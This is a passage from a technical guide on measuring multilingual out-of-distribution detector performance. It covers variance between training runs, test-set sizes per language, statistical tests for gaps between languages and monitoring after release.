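| Italian | 63.2% | 69.2% | 56% | 95% |
| Russian | 64.5% | 71.7% | 55% | 90% |
| Chinese | 62.6% | 70.2% | 50% | 95% |
| Japanese | 60.6% | 67.7% | 42% | 98% |

On XNLI, the runs differed less, by 1.6 to 4.3 points depending on the language. But English scores predicted Turkish scores even less reliably. The version that did better in English also did better in Turkish only 35% of the time. Keung and colleagues think mBERT gradually loses some of what it learned about other languages while it trains on English. A team should therefore choose the model version using development data in the languages it will serve.

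Wu, Van Durme and Dredze (2022), in *Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer is Under-specified Optimization*, offer an explanation for the variation between runs. They fine-tuned one model on the source language alone, with parameters $\theta_{\text{src}}$, and another on both the source and the target language, with parameters $\theta_{\text{both}}$. They then tested mixtures of the two:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{both}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{src}}$$

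As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, performance in the source language hardly changed, while performance in the target language improved steadily. Many sets of parameters therefore work equally well in English, but only some of them also work well in German or Hindi. Training on English data can't select for those sets, so performance in another language depends partly on chance.

The variation is smaller when training includes the target language. *From tests to effect sizes* (Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos, 2025) reanalysed models that find names in text, each trained and tested on one of 61 datasets. With XLM-R, differences between training runs and the choice of test items each gave F1 an average standard deviation of 1.2 points. Ignoring either source of variation would make the results look more certain than they are. The paper concludes that a difference of less than 3 to 4 points on a single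 dataset isn't statistically significant.

Newer models can still vary a lot between runs. According to *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter model scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 in three runs of the same Greek fine-tuning, and no change to the data or training method made as much difference. In *PolERo* (2026), the macro-F1 of English and Romanian text classifiers had a standard deviation of about 0.02 to 0.04 across runs. But an encoder adapted to African languages hardly varied, with averages between 63.5 and 63.6 in three runs (*AfriMTEB and AfriE5*, 2025).

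None of these studies measured how much an OOD detector varies between runs, so a team has to measure this itself. Three runs are too few to estimate the variation. If the results follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be from 0.5 to 6 times the estimate. The range is 0.6 to 2.9 times with five runs and 0.7 to 1.8 with ten.

The requirement applies to the run that the team will deploy. The other runs show whether a retrained model is likely to pass too, but the team still has to test any retrained model.

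### How many items does each language need?

A rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent items has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1 - p)}{n}}$$

and a 95% margin of error of about twice that. For a false alarm rate of 5%, the margin is 4.3 points with 100 items and 1.9 points with 500.

Comparing two languages takes more data than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of telling rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart at the 5% significance level, a team needs

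$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1 - \bar{p})} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1 - p_1) + p_2(1 - p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

items per language, where $\bar{p}$ is the average of the two rates. For 5% and 10%, that is about 435.

Parallel items can reduce this number, because the team can compare results for the same message in both languages. Suppose the detector flags 3% of messages in both languages, 2% only in the first and 7% only in the second. The rates are again 5% and 10%, but about 280 items are enough.

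Measuring the error rate among accepted answers takes more test items, because rejected answers don't count. Yao and colleagues sent 1,000 requests in Javanese to gpt-6-luna, but only 272 answers had high enough confidence scores to be accepted. Of these, 22 were wrong, an error rate of 8.1%, and the upper limit of the 95% interval was 12.0%.

### The gap between best and worst grows by chance

The more languages a team tests, the more likely it is that one will do badly by chance and another well. If the true rates are equal and the errors are independent, the expected gap between the highest and lowest measured rates is about 2.1 standard errors with 4 languages and 3.4 with 14. The table applies this to a detector with a false alarm rate of 5% in every language. Chance alone would produce a gap larger than the one in the last column only 5% of the time.

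| Items per language | Expected gap, 4 languages | Expected gap, 14 languages | 95% limit, 14 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5 points | 7.4 points | 10.3 points |
| 500 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

With 500 items in each of 14 languages, the highest false-alarm rate would typically be about 6.7% and the lowest 3.3%, so the detector would seem to raise twice as many false alarms in one language as in another. If the team fits a separate threshold for each language on another 500 items, errors in the thresholds make the expected gap between the highest and lowest rates about 1.4 times larger.

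Sampling error alone can also make AUROC differ between languages. If the true AUROC is 0.85 in all 14 languages and each is tested on 500 in-distribution and 500 OOD items, the expected gap between the highest and lowest measured AUROC is about 0.04.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that other common measures of inequality between groups, such as the variance, are also too high on average. They correct the variance by subtracting the part that comes from sampling. For $K$ languages with measured rates $Y_\ell$ and average $\bar{Y}$, the estimate is

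$$\frac{1}{K - 1}\sum_\ell (Y_\ell - \bar{Y})^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_\ell \text{SE}_\ell^2$$

Suppose the false alarm rates in four languages are 4%, 5%, 6% and 9%. Their variance is 4.7 squared percentage points. With 500 items per language, sampling error accounts for 1.1 of this, which leaves 3.5, or a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points between languages. With 100 items per language, sampling error would account for 5.6, which is more than the whole variance. The data would then give no evidence of a real difference between languages.

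Lum and colleagues also warn against computing a confidence interval for this estimate by simply resampling the data, because resampling adds its own variation. In their simulations with equal groups, such intervals never contained the true variance. Subtracting about twice the sampling variance in each resample solved the problem.

Their formula assumes that each language has its own items. Parallel items tend to be hard or easy in several languages at once, which makes the chance gap smaller. A shuffling test allows for this:

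1. Calculate the false alarm rate in each language and the gap between the highest and lowest.
2. For each message, randomly reassign the detector's decisions among its language versions.
3. Calculate the gap again, and repeat the shuffling 10,000 times.
4. Find the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one. If it is below 5%, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Yao and colleagues tested which languages differ from English by resampling items, keeping all translations of each item together. They then widened the intervals so that all 50 comparisons would hold at once with 95% probability.

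To show that the detector is good enough, the upper confidence limit of the false alarm rate has to be below 10% in every language. Finding that a gap could be due to chance doesn't show this. If the true rate is 5% everywhere, any one language has an 80% chance of passing with about 190 items. For an 80% chance that all 14 pass, the team needs about 400 items per language, assuming the results are independent. The same check applies to the miss rate, using the OOD items.

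### Languages with no test data

A team can predict performance only roughly from features of a language, such as the amount of pre-training text or its similarity to English. Ahuja and colleagues found that such features often correlate with calibration error, but even a correlation of 0.88 leaves prediction errors almost half as large as the spread between languages.

Language features also can't explain why models differ on the same language, since a prediction based only on the language would be the same for every model. Yao and colleagues found that Tamil had the lowest coverage of all 51 languages with Microsoft's model, at 33%. With Perplexity's model, its coverage was 66%, close to the average.

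Such features are more useful for deciding which languages to test first. *XTREME-R* (Ruder, Constant and colleagues, 2021) found that multilingual models generally do poorly in languages that have little data or use non-Latin scripts.

Researchers have created simple tests in 50 languages from templates, in which a program fills in names and adjectives. A bank could have a translator write templates such as "I lost my card in [city]". This is cheap and can reveal a complete failure, but 500 messages from ten templates provide much less information than 500 separately written messages.

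A small sample of real messages can be enough to rule out poor performance. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 45 randomly chosen accepted messages in a language, the team can be 90% confident that its error rate on accepted messages in that language is at most 5%, but one mistake would be too many to support that conclusion. Without such evidence, messages in the language should go to staff.

### Monitoring after release

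An operator can track the share of flagged messages in each language without any labels. In a language with 1,000 messages a week and a usual flag rate of 5%, the weekly rate will normally stay within about 1.4 percentage points of 5% (the 95% range). With 14 languages, however, alerts set at this range would go off by chance in at least one language about every other week. Setting the limit at three standard errors reduces this to about twice a year. Languages with few messages need to be measured over longer periods, such as a month.

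A change in the flag rate doesn't show what caused it. The detector may be raising more false alarms, or customers may be asking about a new product. Failures can also occur while the rate stays steady. Yao and colleagues tested laya-multilingual, a small open model. It accepted 71% to 83% of XNLI items in every language, but up to 34% of its accepted answers were wrong.

Staff therefore need to review random samples of both flagged and accepted messages in each language. Suppose the detector flags 800 of 10,000 messages. Reviewers check 200 flagged messages and find that 120 are OOD, which suggests that 480 of the 800 are. They check 200 accepted messages and find that 4 are OOD, which suggests that 184 of the 9,200 are. The estimated miss rate is 184 of 664 OOD messages, or 28%, and the estimated false alarm rate is 320 of 9,336 in-distribution messages, or 3.4%.

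The miss rate is very uncertain because it depends on only four messages. The 95% interval for the share of accepted messages that are OOD runs from about 0.5% to 5%, so the miss rate could be roughly 10% to 50%. Reviewing more accepted messages would narrow this range much more than reviewing more flagged ones.

If the classifier runs on another company's servers, the model can change without notice. When Yao and colleagues sent the same requests to gpt-6-luna again on another day, the decision at the threshold changed for about 6% of them, even without a known update. The operator can detect larger changes by rerunning the parallel test set at regular intervals and comparing each language's results with those from before release.
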